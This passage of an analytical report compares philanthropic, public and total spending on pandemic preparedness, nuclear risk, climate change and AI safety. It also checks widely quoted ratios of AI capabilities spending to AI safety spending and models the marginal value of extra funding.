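As with AI safety, multi-year grants make the amount for any one year uncertain. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $10 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to a grant record on Longterm Wiki. The centre also works on ordinary health security, so some of its grant falls outside the narrowest definition. Smaller awards for biosecurity scholarships fell from $2.4 million in 2022 to $0.35 million in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy.

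Other foundations give much more to preparedness in general. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion a year, while WHO and the World Bank count $0.2 billion. Most of the difference could be because WHO and the World Bank looked for extraordinary donations that the largest foundations had announced in early 2022 and left out regular grants. Neither figure measures what donors spend on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation.

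### Aid and government budgets

Aid for pandemic preparedness was small before COVID-19. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington announced in January 2023 that health aid for COVID-19 was 810% higher than all aid for preparedness from 2000 to 2019. That implies preparedness aid totaled about $4.2 billion over those twenty years, or $210 million a year. It peaked in 2020 at over $1 billion in 2022 prices, according to IHME (2024). Most of the 2023 aid went through UN agencies and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research.

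WHO and the World Bank gave a much higher figure for aid before the pandemic. The table shows their estimate of existing spending on preparedness.

| Source of money | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Governments of low- and middle-income countries, with development banks | 14.1 |
| Private sector | 1.6 |
| Pooled funds such as CEPI | 1.4 |
| Aid from one government to another | 1.0 |
| Aid through international agencies | 0.6 |
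| Philanthropy | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **18.9** |

Pooled funds and the two kinds of aid add up to $3 billion a year, 14 times IHME's average for 2000 to 2019. Spending in the later years was probably above that average, but the methods also differ. IHME relies largely on how donors describe individual projects. WHO and the World Bank counted a share of each agency's whole budget, in proportion to how many of its objectives concerned preparedness, so a general health agency could add a lot to their total without running any project labelled pandemic preparedness.

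Their figure for direct aid between governments is also shaky. One method took 5% to 10% of $22.4 billion in health aid, which is $1.1–2.2 billion, not the $0.8–1.6 billion they give. The other took 1% to 2.5% of $40 billion, or $0.4–1 billion. They settled on $1 billion and called it conservative, but it is the top of the second range.

Three-quarters of the $18.9 billion is an estimate that assumes poorer countries' governments spend 3% of their health budgets on preparedness. WHO and the World Bank thought the share was between 1% and 3%. Using 1% instead of 3% lowers the estimate of domestic spending in low- and lower-middle-income countries from $3.7 billion to $1.2 billion.

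The total leaves out what rich countries spend at home. Their governments spend an average of $3,486 per person on health, so 1% to 3% of that would be $35 to $105 per person, or $42 billion to $126 billion for about 1.2 billion people. American budgets suggest this estimate is too high. The US health department has four main programmes that develop, buy and store medicines for emergencies, including one for pandemic influenza. Not counting emergency money for COVID-19, Congress gave them about $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2020 and $3.1 billion, or roughly $9 per American, in 2023. Research agencies and the Pentagon spend more, but even if their spending tripled the total, it would still be less than $35 per person.

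Some of the $3.1 billion is unrelated to pandemics, because the programmes also prepare for chemical and nuclear attacks and for anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person. But a drug that the United States develops for its own citizens may later protect people elsewhere, so leaving out rich countries' spending altogether would understate what the world spends.

Budget requests are a poor measure of spending. In March 2022 President Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, an average of $17.6 billion a year. That yearly average is almost six times what the four programmes received in 2023, but Congress did not approve the plan.

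### How much did experts think was needed?

In June 2021 the G20 High Level Independent Panel, mostly economists and financial experts, asked for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding. The panel started from studies by WHO and the consultancy McKinsey, which listed what the world would need to be prepared, such as laboratories, emergency staff and vaccine factories, and estimated the cost of each.

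The WHO-based estimate was $131 billion over five years, and the McKinsey estimate was $194 billion. The panel's total was $171 billion, or $34 billion a year. The panel's figures for surveillance and health systems are close to the midpoint of the two estimates, but for medical supplies it used the higher figure, $34 billion instead of $19 billion. The panel also assumed that countries would need to spend 60% of the ten-year cost in the first five years to catch up, so the yearly need would fall by a third afterwards.

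The panel put the international share at $78 billion over five years. It assigned donors the full cost of global functions, 88% of the cost in low-income countries, and 24% of the cost in middle-income countries. The rest would come from national budgets.

The panel left out the cost of responding to outbreaks and of several measures that would also make a pandemic less harmful. Containing antimicrobial resistance, in which germs stop responding to drugs, would cost another $9 billion a year. Strengthening health systems in general would add $89 billion in international funding over five years to the $75 billion the panel asked for.

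WHO and the World Bank estimated the need at $31.1 billion a year in March 2022. They revised the panel's costings, dropped some items and arrived at $26.4 billion for low- and middle-income countries and $4.7 billion for global functions. Then they worked out how much of this lacked funding:

gap for countries: $7.0 billion

gap for global functions: $4.7 billion × 75% ≈ $3.5 billion

total international gap: $10.5 billion

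The first line assumes that donors fund all of the need in the poorest countries and up to 60% of it in lower-middle-income ones, and that governments already spend 3% of their health budgets on preparedness. If governments spend only 1%, the gap for countries rises to $9.3 billion and the total to $12.8 billion. The second line assumes that existing institutions cover a quarter of the global cost.

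The panel's $34 billion is money needed on top of current spending, whereas WHO and the World Bank's $31.1 billion is the total need, from which they subtracted current spending to find the gap. Since they built on the panel's costings, they may have subtracted spending that those costings already excluded, which would make their gap too small. A later World Bank paper, *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response*, describes the $31 billion as additional.

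Comparisons of aid with the target have a similar problem. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* put preparedness aid in 2020 and 2021 at 12.2% of the panel's target. That percentage matches $1.8 billion in aid over two years divided by a target of $15 billion for one year. The yearly figure is about 6%, and even that overstates the progress, because the panel wanted the $15 billion in addition to existing aid.

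In the systematic review *Financing for pandemic preparedness*, Duran Fernandez (2024) concluded that nobody can accurately measure the shortfall without a formal definition of preparedness. The estimates are still good enough to show that donors gave far less than either group of experts wanted.

### The Pandemic Fund

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund in September 2022 to pay for preparedness in poorer countries. The G20 panel had wanted a fund with $10 billion a year. Donors had pledged $1.3 billion by the launch, according to Devpolicy's *Coughing up the funds for pandemic preparedness* (2022), and $1.7 billion by July 2023, according to WHO (2023). The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) puts the money raised by the end of 2024 at around $2 billion.

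The $2 billion spread over the 28 months since the launch is about $0.9 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the panel proposed. The fund awarded $338 million in its first round of grants in 2023 and $547 million in its second in 2024. *State of the World's Preparedness* (2023), by the GPMB, an expert board convened by WHO and the World Bank, criticizes governments for failing to secure money on the scale required.

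### The Biological Weapons Convention and McDonald's

Ord's best-known comparison is between the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons, and that of an average McDonald's. In his book, he gives the treaty's budget as $1.4 million a year and the cost of running the restaurant as $2.8 million. The treaty has "just four employees", according to Wiblin and colleagues' summary of the comparison.

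An average McDonald's restaurant does cost more to run than the treaty, and its sales also exceed the treaty's budget. In 2018 McDonald's spent about $8.3 billion running the restaurants it owned, which averaged 2,950 over the year, or $2.8 million each. The company owned only about 7% of the restaurants that carried its name, but the whole chain of some 37,500 restaurants sold around $96 billion of food, or $2.6 million each.

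Ord's 2020 count of four staff is also roughly right. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) describes a support unit of three people that was at risk of closing because member states had not paid their contributions. The members agreed to add one post in December 2022. Ord's count may have included someone on temporary funding.

Governments gave the Biological Weapons Convention almost no capacity of its own. Its small budget pays for meetings and the support unit. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards cost over 100 times as much, mainly because the agency has inspectors. The convention has none, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Doubling its budget would therefore help diplomats prepare but would not allow them to inspect laboratories.

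The treaty's budget is a poor measure of total biosecurity spending. In 2023, the four American programmes alone received about 2,200 times as much. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Johns Hopkins centre, at $3.3 million a year, was more than twice the treaty's budget. Each member country must also enforce the ban on its own territory, and the budget excludes the cost of its police, customs officers and laboratory inspectors.

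### How many people work on the worst pandemics?

Nobody seems to have published a count of people working on catastrophic biological risks comparable to McAleese's count for AI safety. As a rough guess based on grants, $25–40 million a year would pay for about 125 to 270 people at the cost per employee assumed for nuclear work. This leaves out government scientists and university researchers with public grants, who may well be more numerous, but includes people at institutions such as Johns Hopkins who spend part of their time on ordinary outbreaks.

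A count of everyone who tracks infectious diseases or develops vaccines would include many thousands of people, most of whom have never worked on a disease that could end civilisation.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The United States had supplied $700 million of the Pandemic Fund's $2 billion, so the fund was vulnerable when the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the country's aid agency, in 2025. The Independent Panel estimated that the loss of USAID's money would cost 23 economies at least 1% of their national income, and eight of them 3%. It also warned that outbreak detection would suffer. Much of this aid went to other purposes, such as treating HIV, but the clinics and laboratories it funded are often the first to detect new diseases.

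In May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth below the original proposal. The US withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Researchers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly for a new virus, but the department argued that other kinds were safer and worked better against respiratory infections.

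Philanthropy can't replace sums of this size. Wiblin said in his introduction to a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars and hoped to pay out hundreds of millions more. Its grants are becoming harder to assign to a single risk. *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*, a list from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives, includes $2.17 million for the advocacy group Global Shield in February 2025. The entry itself is labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so anyone adding up spending on both causes could count it twice.

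## How much was spent on climate change?

In 2023, foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to slow climate change. Total climate finance was about $1.9 trillion. This also includes money that governments, banks, companies and households put into things such as wind farms and electric cars.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to cut emissions | $6–10 billion | $7.5–12.5 billion | $7.8–12.8 billion | $9.3–15.8 billion |
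| Part given by foundations | $2.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Public energy research in richer countries | About $22.5 billion | $23.6 billion | About $25 billion | $26.5 billion |
| Climate aid to developing countries | $83 billion | $90 billion | $116 billion | $133 billion |
| All climate finance | $1,021 billion | $1,330 billion | $1,627 billion | $1,891 billion |

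The rows overlap, because climate finance includes aid and donations, so adding them up would count some money twice.

### Donations

The ClimateWorks Foundation, which advises climate donors, has published a yearly estimate of climate giving since 2020. Desanlis, Matsumae and colleagues (2021), in *Funding trends 2021*, put individual giving in 2020 at $4 billion to $8 billion and foundation giving at $1.9 billion. They were much more certain about the foundation figure.

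The foundation figures come from more than 90 large climate funders, supplemented by tax forms and other public records. According to *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), the foundation counts money in the year a funder pays it, where that year is known. A $50 million gift paid over ten years adds $5 million a year. In McAleese's chart of AI safety grants, all $50 million would appear in the first year. Totals for past years also change as new data arrive. The 2020 estimate for foundations, for example, has risen from $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion.

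The estimate for individuals is much weaker than the $4.8 billion estimate for foundations, which is a minimum. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 2023 total comes from individuals. The consultancies Barton Consulting and Wealth-X estimated that individuals gave about $10.5 billion in 2023, not counting the largest gifts, which would add $0.2 billion to $1.9 billion. After further checks, Esmaeili and colleagues chose a range of $5 billion to $11 billion for all giving by individuals. The consultancies' central figure is almost at the top of that range, so the true number may well be lower.

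Year-to-year changes are also uncertain, because each range comes from a different edition. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* (2022) gives the range for 2021. ClimateWorks (2023) described giving as stagnant in 2022, but the revised figures show that foundation giving rose by 24% that year.

80,000 Hours' 2024 estimate of $6 billion to $10 billion for climate change is the same as the range for 2020 and was probably out of date. The 2023 range is 9 to 16 times 80,000 Hours' $1 billion estimate for pandemic philanthropy, compared with 6 to 10 times using its own climate estimate.

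All these donations are for mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Adaptation, which helps people cope with a hotter climate, received at least another $600 million from foundations in 2023. One donor, the Bezos Earth Fund, awarded $791 million in 2020, roughly ten times what all donors gave to AI safety in 2023.

### Energy research and climate aid

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly rich countries, collects government budgets for energy research and demonstration projects. ITIF's *Public Energy RD&D Budgets for IEA Members Increased in 2021* (2022) reports $23.6 billion for 2021, 5% more than in 2020 after inflation. Modern Power Systems reports $26.5 billion for 2023, 6% more than in 2022. The table's figures for 2020 and 2022 are calculated from those growth rates.

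Some of this research has little to do with climate change, because the budgets cover all energy, including fossil fuels. Kizhakedath reports in *IEA report on Energy Technology R&D Budgets* that energy efficiency received 24% of the money in 2023 and nuclear power 21%.

The member countries' budgets also leave out China. IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* puts public spending on low-carbon energy research worldwide at about $35.5 billion in 2022. Energi Media's *Energy innovation investment remained resilient to shocks in a turbulent 2022* notes that state-owned companies provide a significant share of China's public spending, so part of that spending resembles company research in other countries.

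Climate aid is larger. Rich countries promised to provide or attract $100 billion a year for climate projects in developing countries from 2020. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) says they missed the goal in 2020 and 2021 and met it in 2022. The 2023 total was $132.8 billion, of which $109.9 billion was public money. The other $22.9 billion was private investment that public money helped attract, for example through loan guarantees. About a quarter of the total went to adaptation, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

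Research budgets and public aid totaled about $136 billion in 2023. That leaves out most of what governments spend at home, such as subsidies for electric cars, so dedicated public spending was probably higher. But aid includes loans, which recipients have to repay.

### What climate finance includes

The largest totals come from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory group. Its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 30 data sources to count investments that directly or indirectly benefit mitigation or adaptation. In 2023, banks and other commercial financial institutions provided $549 billion, households $335 billion and companies $272 billion.

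The estimated total for 2023 changed less between editions than its components did. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) put the total at $1,903 billion, less than 1% above the later edition's figure. But it attributed $470 billion to households, $135 billion more than the later edition, and only $57 billion to grants, compared with $122 billion in the later edition.

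From 2018 to 2023, over 90% of climate finance was debt or equity on which lenders and investors expected a market return, whereas AI safety grants are not repaid. If a bank lends $80 million for a solar farm and the owner invests $20 million, climate finance rises by $100 million, although both expect to make a profit. Even the $122 billion in grants must have come mostly from governments, since all climate donors together gave at most about $16 billion.

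The count also includes the full price of things when people would have bought some version of them anyway. Suppose a family pays $40,000 for an electric car when a similar petrol car costs $32,000. The Climate Policy Initiative counts the full $40,000, while the IEA's investment figures include only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle, here $8,000. This helps explain why Abraham and colleagues report $492 billion for transport in 2024 and the IEA reports $312 billion, though the first figure also covers railways and other public transport.

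The Climate Policy Initiative is stricter in other respects, leaving out nuclear power and nearly all spending on electricity grids, for which the IEA counts $388 billion. The two organisations' totals for 2024 are almost the same ($2,008 billion and $2,031 billion without fossil fuels) only because large differences cancel out.

Much of the investment in power plants would also have happened without concern about the climate. The cost of solar electricity fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new large renewable plants now produce cheaper power than new fossil-fuel plants. A company that needs a power station may choose solar panels simply to save money. However, earlier subsidies and research helped to bring the price down, so some of today's profitable investment exists because of government spending from when solar power was still unprofitable.

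There is still a good argument for counting all of this spending. A solar farm cuts emissions whatever its owner's motives, and a problem that investors help to solve for profit is less neglected than one that depends on charity. But a comparable AI safety total would have to include company spending on making chatbots follow instructions and university research on robustness, which McAleese mostly left out.

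### How the multiple over AI safety changes

The next table divides several climate totals for 2023 by AI safety spending in the same year.

| Climate total | AI safety total | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations: $4.8 billion | Donors: $77–90 million | 53–62 |
| All donors: $9.3–15.8 billion | Donors: $77–90 million | 100–205 |
| Energy research and public aid: $136 billion | US and British programmes: about $50 million | 2,700 |
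| All climate finance: $1,891 billion | Donors, companies and public science: about $120 million | 16,000 |
| All climate finance: $1,891 billion | Donors: $77–90 million | 21,000–25,000 |

The first row may be the closest match, because large funders also gave nearly all the money for AI safety. The third row is uncertain, because it assumes that Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce spent its money evenly over three years.

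The ratio of climate spending to AI safety spending becomes 120 to 200 times larger if we count all climate finance instead of only donations, but still count only grants for AI safety. The fourth row adds company and public science spending on AI safety, which corrects only a little of this increase. The $120 million in that row uses the narrow definition of AI safety almost throughout, whereas climate finance includes anything that lowers emissions.

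A broader AI safety total would change the multiple more. Researchers published at least 12,000 AI safety articles in 2023, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition. If each cost as much as one year of an American graduate scholarship, $49,000, the research would have cost about $590 million, and climate finance would have been about 3,200 times as large. The cost per article is a guess, but the result shows how much the multiple depends on counting spending on both problems equally broadly.

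Philanthropic spending on climate change was 120 to 200 times spending on AI safety in 2020, based on Hilton's figure of $50 million for AI safety, and the multiple was about the same in 2023. With the bottom of Ord's range, $10 million, the 2020 multiple would be 600 to 1,000.

*Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) mentions about 35 million clean energy jobs in 2023. Many of those workers install or maintain equipment, so comparing them with the roughly 400 AI safety researchers would have the same problem as comparing climate finance with grants. At $150,000 to $200,000 per employee, the $4.8 billion from foundations would pay for 24,000 to 32,000 people. The true number is probably higher, because salaries are lower in many of the countries where climate groups work.

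### Should only extreme warming count?

If climate spending were counted as strictly as McAleese counted AI safety spending, the total would cover only extreme warming, such as a rise of more than 6°C. Most climate policy is about smaller rises. The world was on a path to 2.7°C of warming, according to a 2021 UN report cited by Desanlis and colleagues. The Climate Policy Initiative quotes an estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce world economic output by 30% by 2100. That loss would be a disaster but would not end civilisation. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at about 1 in 1,000, far below his figure for engineered pandemics.

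The same work reduces both moderate and extreme warming, which makes a strict count difficult. The climate may respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than expected, and every tonne that a wind farm has kept out of the air would then matter more. Mitigation made up 94% of climate finance in 2023, and on this view nearly all of it belongs in the strict count. Most adaptation money does not, since a sea wall built for half a metre of sea-level rise would be of little use against several metres. The broad definition of AI safety includes more work that does not also reduce extreme risks, such as correcting bias in face classifiers.

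A narrower count could include only work meant mainly to prevent or survive the worst cases, such as research on thresholds beyond which warming would reinforce itself. That figure cannot be calculated from the totals above, because they are broken down by sector, place and type of funder, not by how much warming the money is meant to prevent.

Funding for carbon dioxide removal is a rough proxy for spending on catastrophic climate risk, because removal could lower temperatures even if countries fail to control their emissions. Foundations gave it $830 million from 2019 to 2023, an average of $166 million a year, which is about twice what donors gave to AI safety in 2023. The proxy is rough because ordinary plans for reaching net-zero emissions also rely on carbon dioxide removal, and the category includes planting trees.

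Some donors give extra weight to bad outcomes. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes a search for projects that do especially well in scenarios "where progress is needed most", though such projects may also help if warming stays moderate. The fund reported giving $40 million in 2025.

Without a total for donations aimed at extreme warming, the comparison depends on their assumed share of all climate donations. If that share was 10% in 2023, they would amount to 10 to 20 times the grants for AI safety. The two sums would be equal at a share between 0.5% and 1%. A strict count could therefore remove the gap, but only by excluding almost all the work that lowers emissions.

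### Changes since 2023

Climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024, but its growth slowed from 16% the year before to 6%. Abraham and colleagues' preliminary estimate for 2025 is $2.06 trillion, up about 2.5%. Public spending on energy research in the IEA's member countries grew by only 1% in 2024, to $26.8 billion, according to GreentechLead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation*.

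Climate aid rose to $136.7 billion in 2024, entirely because of private investment. Public climate aid fell to $106.2 billion and may fall further, since total development aid dropped by 23% in 2025.

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to address climate change in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropy. Menon and Dooley report early signs that climate funding held steady or rose in 2025. AI safety grants grew much more, to about $541 million in 2025. If climate donors gave the same amount in 2025 as in 2024, they gave 22 to 34 times as much as AI safety donors, down from 100 to 205 times in 2023.

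## Do the widely quoted ratios hold up?

Discussions of AI safety funding usually compare it with spending on AI capabilities. The quoted ratios range from 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1 for money, and from 30 to 1 up to more than 300 to 1 for researchers. Several seem to have no published calculation behind them.

### Where the money ratios come from

The ratio of 100 to 1 dates back to at least February 2017, when a commenter on *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?* wrote that AI research had "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research. Farquhar put 2016 safety spending at $6.6 million, so at that ratio AI research would have received about $660 million.

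80,000 Hours made a similar claim in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a critical essay by Sadoff, a Harvard student, quotes the charity as saying that "over 100 times as much" went into developing AI as into reducing its risks, which received $9 million. The $9 million matches Farquhar's forecast for 2017, but the basis for the larger sum is unclear. Still, "over 100 times" was probably a safe lower limit, because it required only $900 million of spending on AI development, less than DeepMind alone spent in 2020.

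Hilton contrasted "around $50 million" of safety spending in 2020 with "billions" for capabilities, but gave no ratio. His guess of about $13 billion for capabilities implies a ratio of about 260 to 1. If capabilities spending was between $4 billion and $40 billion, and safety spending was within Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million, the ratio could have been anywhere from 80 to 4,000.

The best documented ratio is 250 to 1, which Founders Pledge researcher Tom Barnes used in a report on advanced AI and explained in a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*. He divided about $25 billion of generative AI investment in 2023 by about $100 million of philanthropic spending on safety. Both numbers are close to those in earlier sections.

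Barnes called the ratio conservative, partly because people expected hundreds of billions of dollars to go into AI in later years while safety funding stagnated. Those expectations were a reason to predict a higher ratio later, but they don't show that the 2023 ratio was too low. He also mentioned the British government's £100 million for its AI taskforce but did not count it. Counting all of it in 2023 would lower the ratio to about 110 to 1, and counting a third would give about 175 to 1.

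He guessed that the ratio for spending inside the companies was 100 to 1. Safety teams at four companies cost an estimated $32 million in 2023, so his guess would be right if those companies spent about $3.2 billion in total. That is plausible, since DeepMind's expenses were around $1 billion. He also guessed that 10% to 20% of the staff at DeepMind and Anthropic worked on safety. The team sizes used in the $32 million estimate support this for Anthropic, where 10 to 40 safety researchers made up 6% to 24% of 164 employees, but not for DeepMind, where 5 to 20 made up about 1% or less of roughly 1,700 employees.

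### Ratios credited to Stuart Russell

People attribute larger ratios to Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One is 10,000 to 1, but neither the original statement nor a calculation behind it seems to be available. Russell (2023) made a different comparison in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, his evidence to a US Senate forum. He quoted Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce, as reporting that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop general AI in the first three months of 2023. Russell put this at about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period.

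That budget pays for every kind of science, so the ten-to-one ratio doesn't measure safety funding. The agency's AI safety programme alone was due to award $10 million that year, or $2.5 million a quarter. Dividing $20 billion by $2.5 million gives 8,000. There is no evidence that anybody calculated the 10,000 this way, but treating one government programme as the whole field can produce a ratio of similar size.

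The $20 billion for the first quarter is also a poor guide to the rest of 2023. The AI Index counted only $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI for the whole year, so the first quarter must have been exceptional. It probably included Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Multiplying the $20 billion by four would give $80 billion, or 1,000 times what donors gave to AI safety. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, which argues for more spending on alignment, uses a ratio of 1,000 to 1, though the basis for that ratio is also unclear.

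In 2026 Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, was citing a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of one of his podcast interviews, credits Russell with the claim that for every $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful, $1 goes to making it safe. StationLM's summary of Harris's 2026 interview on The Great Simplification credits Russell with an analysis of the funding gap, but we found no such analysis.

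The ratio of 2,000 to 1 may still be roughly right, depending on which totals are compared. All corporate investment in AI in 2023 was about 2,100 times the $90 million or so that donors may have given to safety. The ratio fits the 2025 figures less well. Donors gave about $541 million that year, so capabilities spending would have had to exceed $1 trillion. The four largest builders of data centres spent $410 billion, and not all of that was for AI.

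### Ratios of people

Harris had used a much lower ratio in 2023, when he and Raskin described in their presentation "The AI Dilemma" a "30 to one gap" between people who make AI more powerful and people who work on safety. They gave no source, but the number is reasonable. With 400 safety researchers, it implies 12,000 capabilities researchers, which is within the range of 10,000 to 20,000 for people trying to improve general methods.

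The ratio of 30 in the first talk compares people, while the ratio of 2,000 in the second, three years later, compares money, so the two together don't show how much the gap grew. Much of the money for capabilities pays for computing, so the ratio of money would be higher than the ratio of people even if nothing had changed between the talks.

Aschenbrenner's ratio of 333 to 1 compares a strict count of 300 safety researchers with a loose count of 100,000 capabilities researchers. More recently, the charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control and under 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI, a ratio of less than 10 to 1. The safety field grew between the two estimates, but most of the difference comes from counting only researchers who work on the most advanced systems.

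Barnes guessed that people working on AI capabilities outnumbered those working on safety by at least 100 to 1, and perhaps by 1,000 to 1 if less advanced research is included. His lower guess is two to four times the ratio that the conference papers and McAleese's headcount suggest.

### The money ratio for 2023

The next table divides each measure of capabilities spending by three totals for AI safety in 2023. The two narrow totals are $80 million, which counts only donors, and $120 million, which also includes company teams and public science. The broad total is the earlier guess of $590 million for 12,000 safety articles. DeepMind's expenses are from 2020.

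| Capabilities measure | Donors, narrow ($80 million) | All sources, mostly narrow ($120 million) | Broad ($590 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing GPT-4: about $150 million | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| One laboratory, DeepMind: $1.3 billion | 16 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Investment in generative AI: $25.2 billion | 315 | 210 | 43 |
| Private investment in AI start-ups: $96.0 billion | 1,200 | 800 | 163 |
| All corporate investment in AI: $189.2 billion | 2,365 | 1,577 | 321 |

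The ratio depends most on the choice of capabilities measure. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the ratio by about 1,300, while replacing donors' grants with the broad safety total divides it by about seven. The top two rows are minimums because they cover only one model and one company. The three measures of industry-wide investment change the ratio by a factor of 7.5, about as much as the choice of safety total does.

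The ratio also depends on which year's investment is used. Investors put about $3 billion into generative AI in 2022. Dividing that by the 2023 safety grants would give 38 to 1 instead of 315 to 1.

Capabilities received more than safety in every cell of the two narrow columns, even when the development of GPT-4 is the only capabilities spending counted. The broad safety total was larger than the cost of that one model but smaller than the expenses of one laboratory. The lowest ratio for the whole industry is 43. It would fall to about 10 if each safety article had cost $200,000, which is possible for work by salaried researchers, but it would take a far larger error to bring the ratio to 1. No cell reaches 10,000. Even if all corporate investment counted as capabilities spending, safety spending would have to be as low as $19 million to produce that ratio.

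The range of ratios narrows when AI investment and safety funding are counted equally strictly. Generative AI investment was 210 times the narrow safety total from all sources, and the two broader investment measures were 163 and 321 times the broad safety total. A ratio in the low hundreds is a fair description of 2023, and 250 to 1 is within that range. The agreement is partly luck, because generative AI investment is only a rough measure of research spending.

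### Four risks at three funding levels

The next table compares funding for AI safety with funding for other catastrophic risks. It gives totals for 2023 or the nearest available estimate, with blanks where no usable total exists.

| Risk | Philanthropic funding | Dedicated public spending | All spending that bears on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, narrow definition | $77–90 million | Up to $50 million | $120–160 million |
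| AI safety, broad definition | | | About $0.6 billion |
| Nuclear risk | $30–42 million | $2.7 billion | $3–10 billion, without weapons |
| Pandemics that could threaten civilisation | $25–40 million from Open Philanthropy | | Under $10 billion |
| All pandemics | $0.2–1 billion | About $20 billion | At least $22 billion |
| Climate change | $9.3–15.8 billion | At least $136 billion | $1,891 billion |

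The two public pandemic figures combine the WHO and World Bank estimate with funding for the four American programmes for emergency medicines. They leave out most domestic spending by other rich countries. The public figure for AI again spreads the British taskforce's money over three years.

Donors gave about twice as much to AI safety as to all work on nuclear risk, and more than Open Philanthropy gave to biosecurity. The claim that AI was the most neglected of the four risks therefore depends on funding from outside philanthropy. Governments spent more than 50 times as much on nuclear risk as on AI safety, and about 400 times as much on pandemics.

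AI safety has the smallest known total in the last column on either definition. But the table has no lower limit for the worst pandemics and no total for work on extreme warming, so it can't show that AI safety received less than every other risk on an equally strict definition.

### Does a small budget make extra money more valuable?

People usually quote these figures to argue that an extra dollar for AI safety does unusually much good. One way to make the argument precise is to assume that the benefit of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its funding:

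benefit = k × ln(F)

benefit of an extra dollar ≈ k / F

F is the field's yearly funding, and k sets how much more good the field does each time its funding grows by a given factor. Doubling the funding adds 0.69k to the good done, whether funding rises from $50 million to $100 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. If two fields have the same k, an extra dollar does 200 times as much good in a $50 million field as in a $10 billion field, because the larger field has 200 times the funding.

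Capabilities spending doesn't appear in this formula. If investors had put $50 billion into generative AI in 2023 instead of $25 billion, the ratio would have doubled from 250 to 1 to 500 to 1, but the value of an extra dollar for safety would have changed only if the investment had changed k. It might have raised k by making dangerous systems more likely, or lowered it by leaving researchers less time. Sadoff similarly objects that spending in a parallel field is a poor benchmark for neglect because the cost of good policy varies so much.

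A commenter on *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?* pointed out that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that stay up as a separate subject, and found it weird to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure that it does what it should. This is a good reason to ask AI companies what they spend on safety. But the right share depends on how hard the safety problem is, so 1% could be plenty for one technology and far too little for another.

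The assumption of equal k is very strong. It means that another $50 million for AI safety would do as much good as another $10 billion for the larger field. If k is ten times higher in the larger field, AI safety's advantage falls from 200 times to 20 times, and if k is 200 times higher, the advantage disappears.

One reason to expect larger fields to have a higher k is that governments and investors tend to fund work that gets results. Solar power attracted hundreds of billions of dollars partly because each round of investment made it cheaper. But some problems may lack money because the people who would benefit have no influence. 80,000 Hours points out that future generations can't vote or buy things. A small budget could therefore mean that a problem is hard to solve, or that nobody with money gains from solving it.

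80,000 Hours tried to estimate k directly by asking what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved if direct effort doubled. For AI, according to Sadoff, it estimated that doubling funding would reduce the risk by 1%. Dividing 1% by 0.69 gives a k of 1.44% of the risk. In a $50 million field, an extra $1 million would then remove about 0.03% of the risk.

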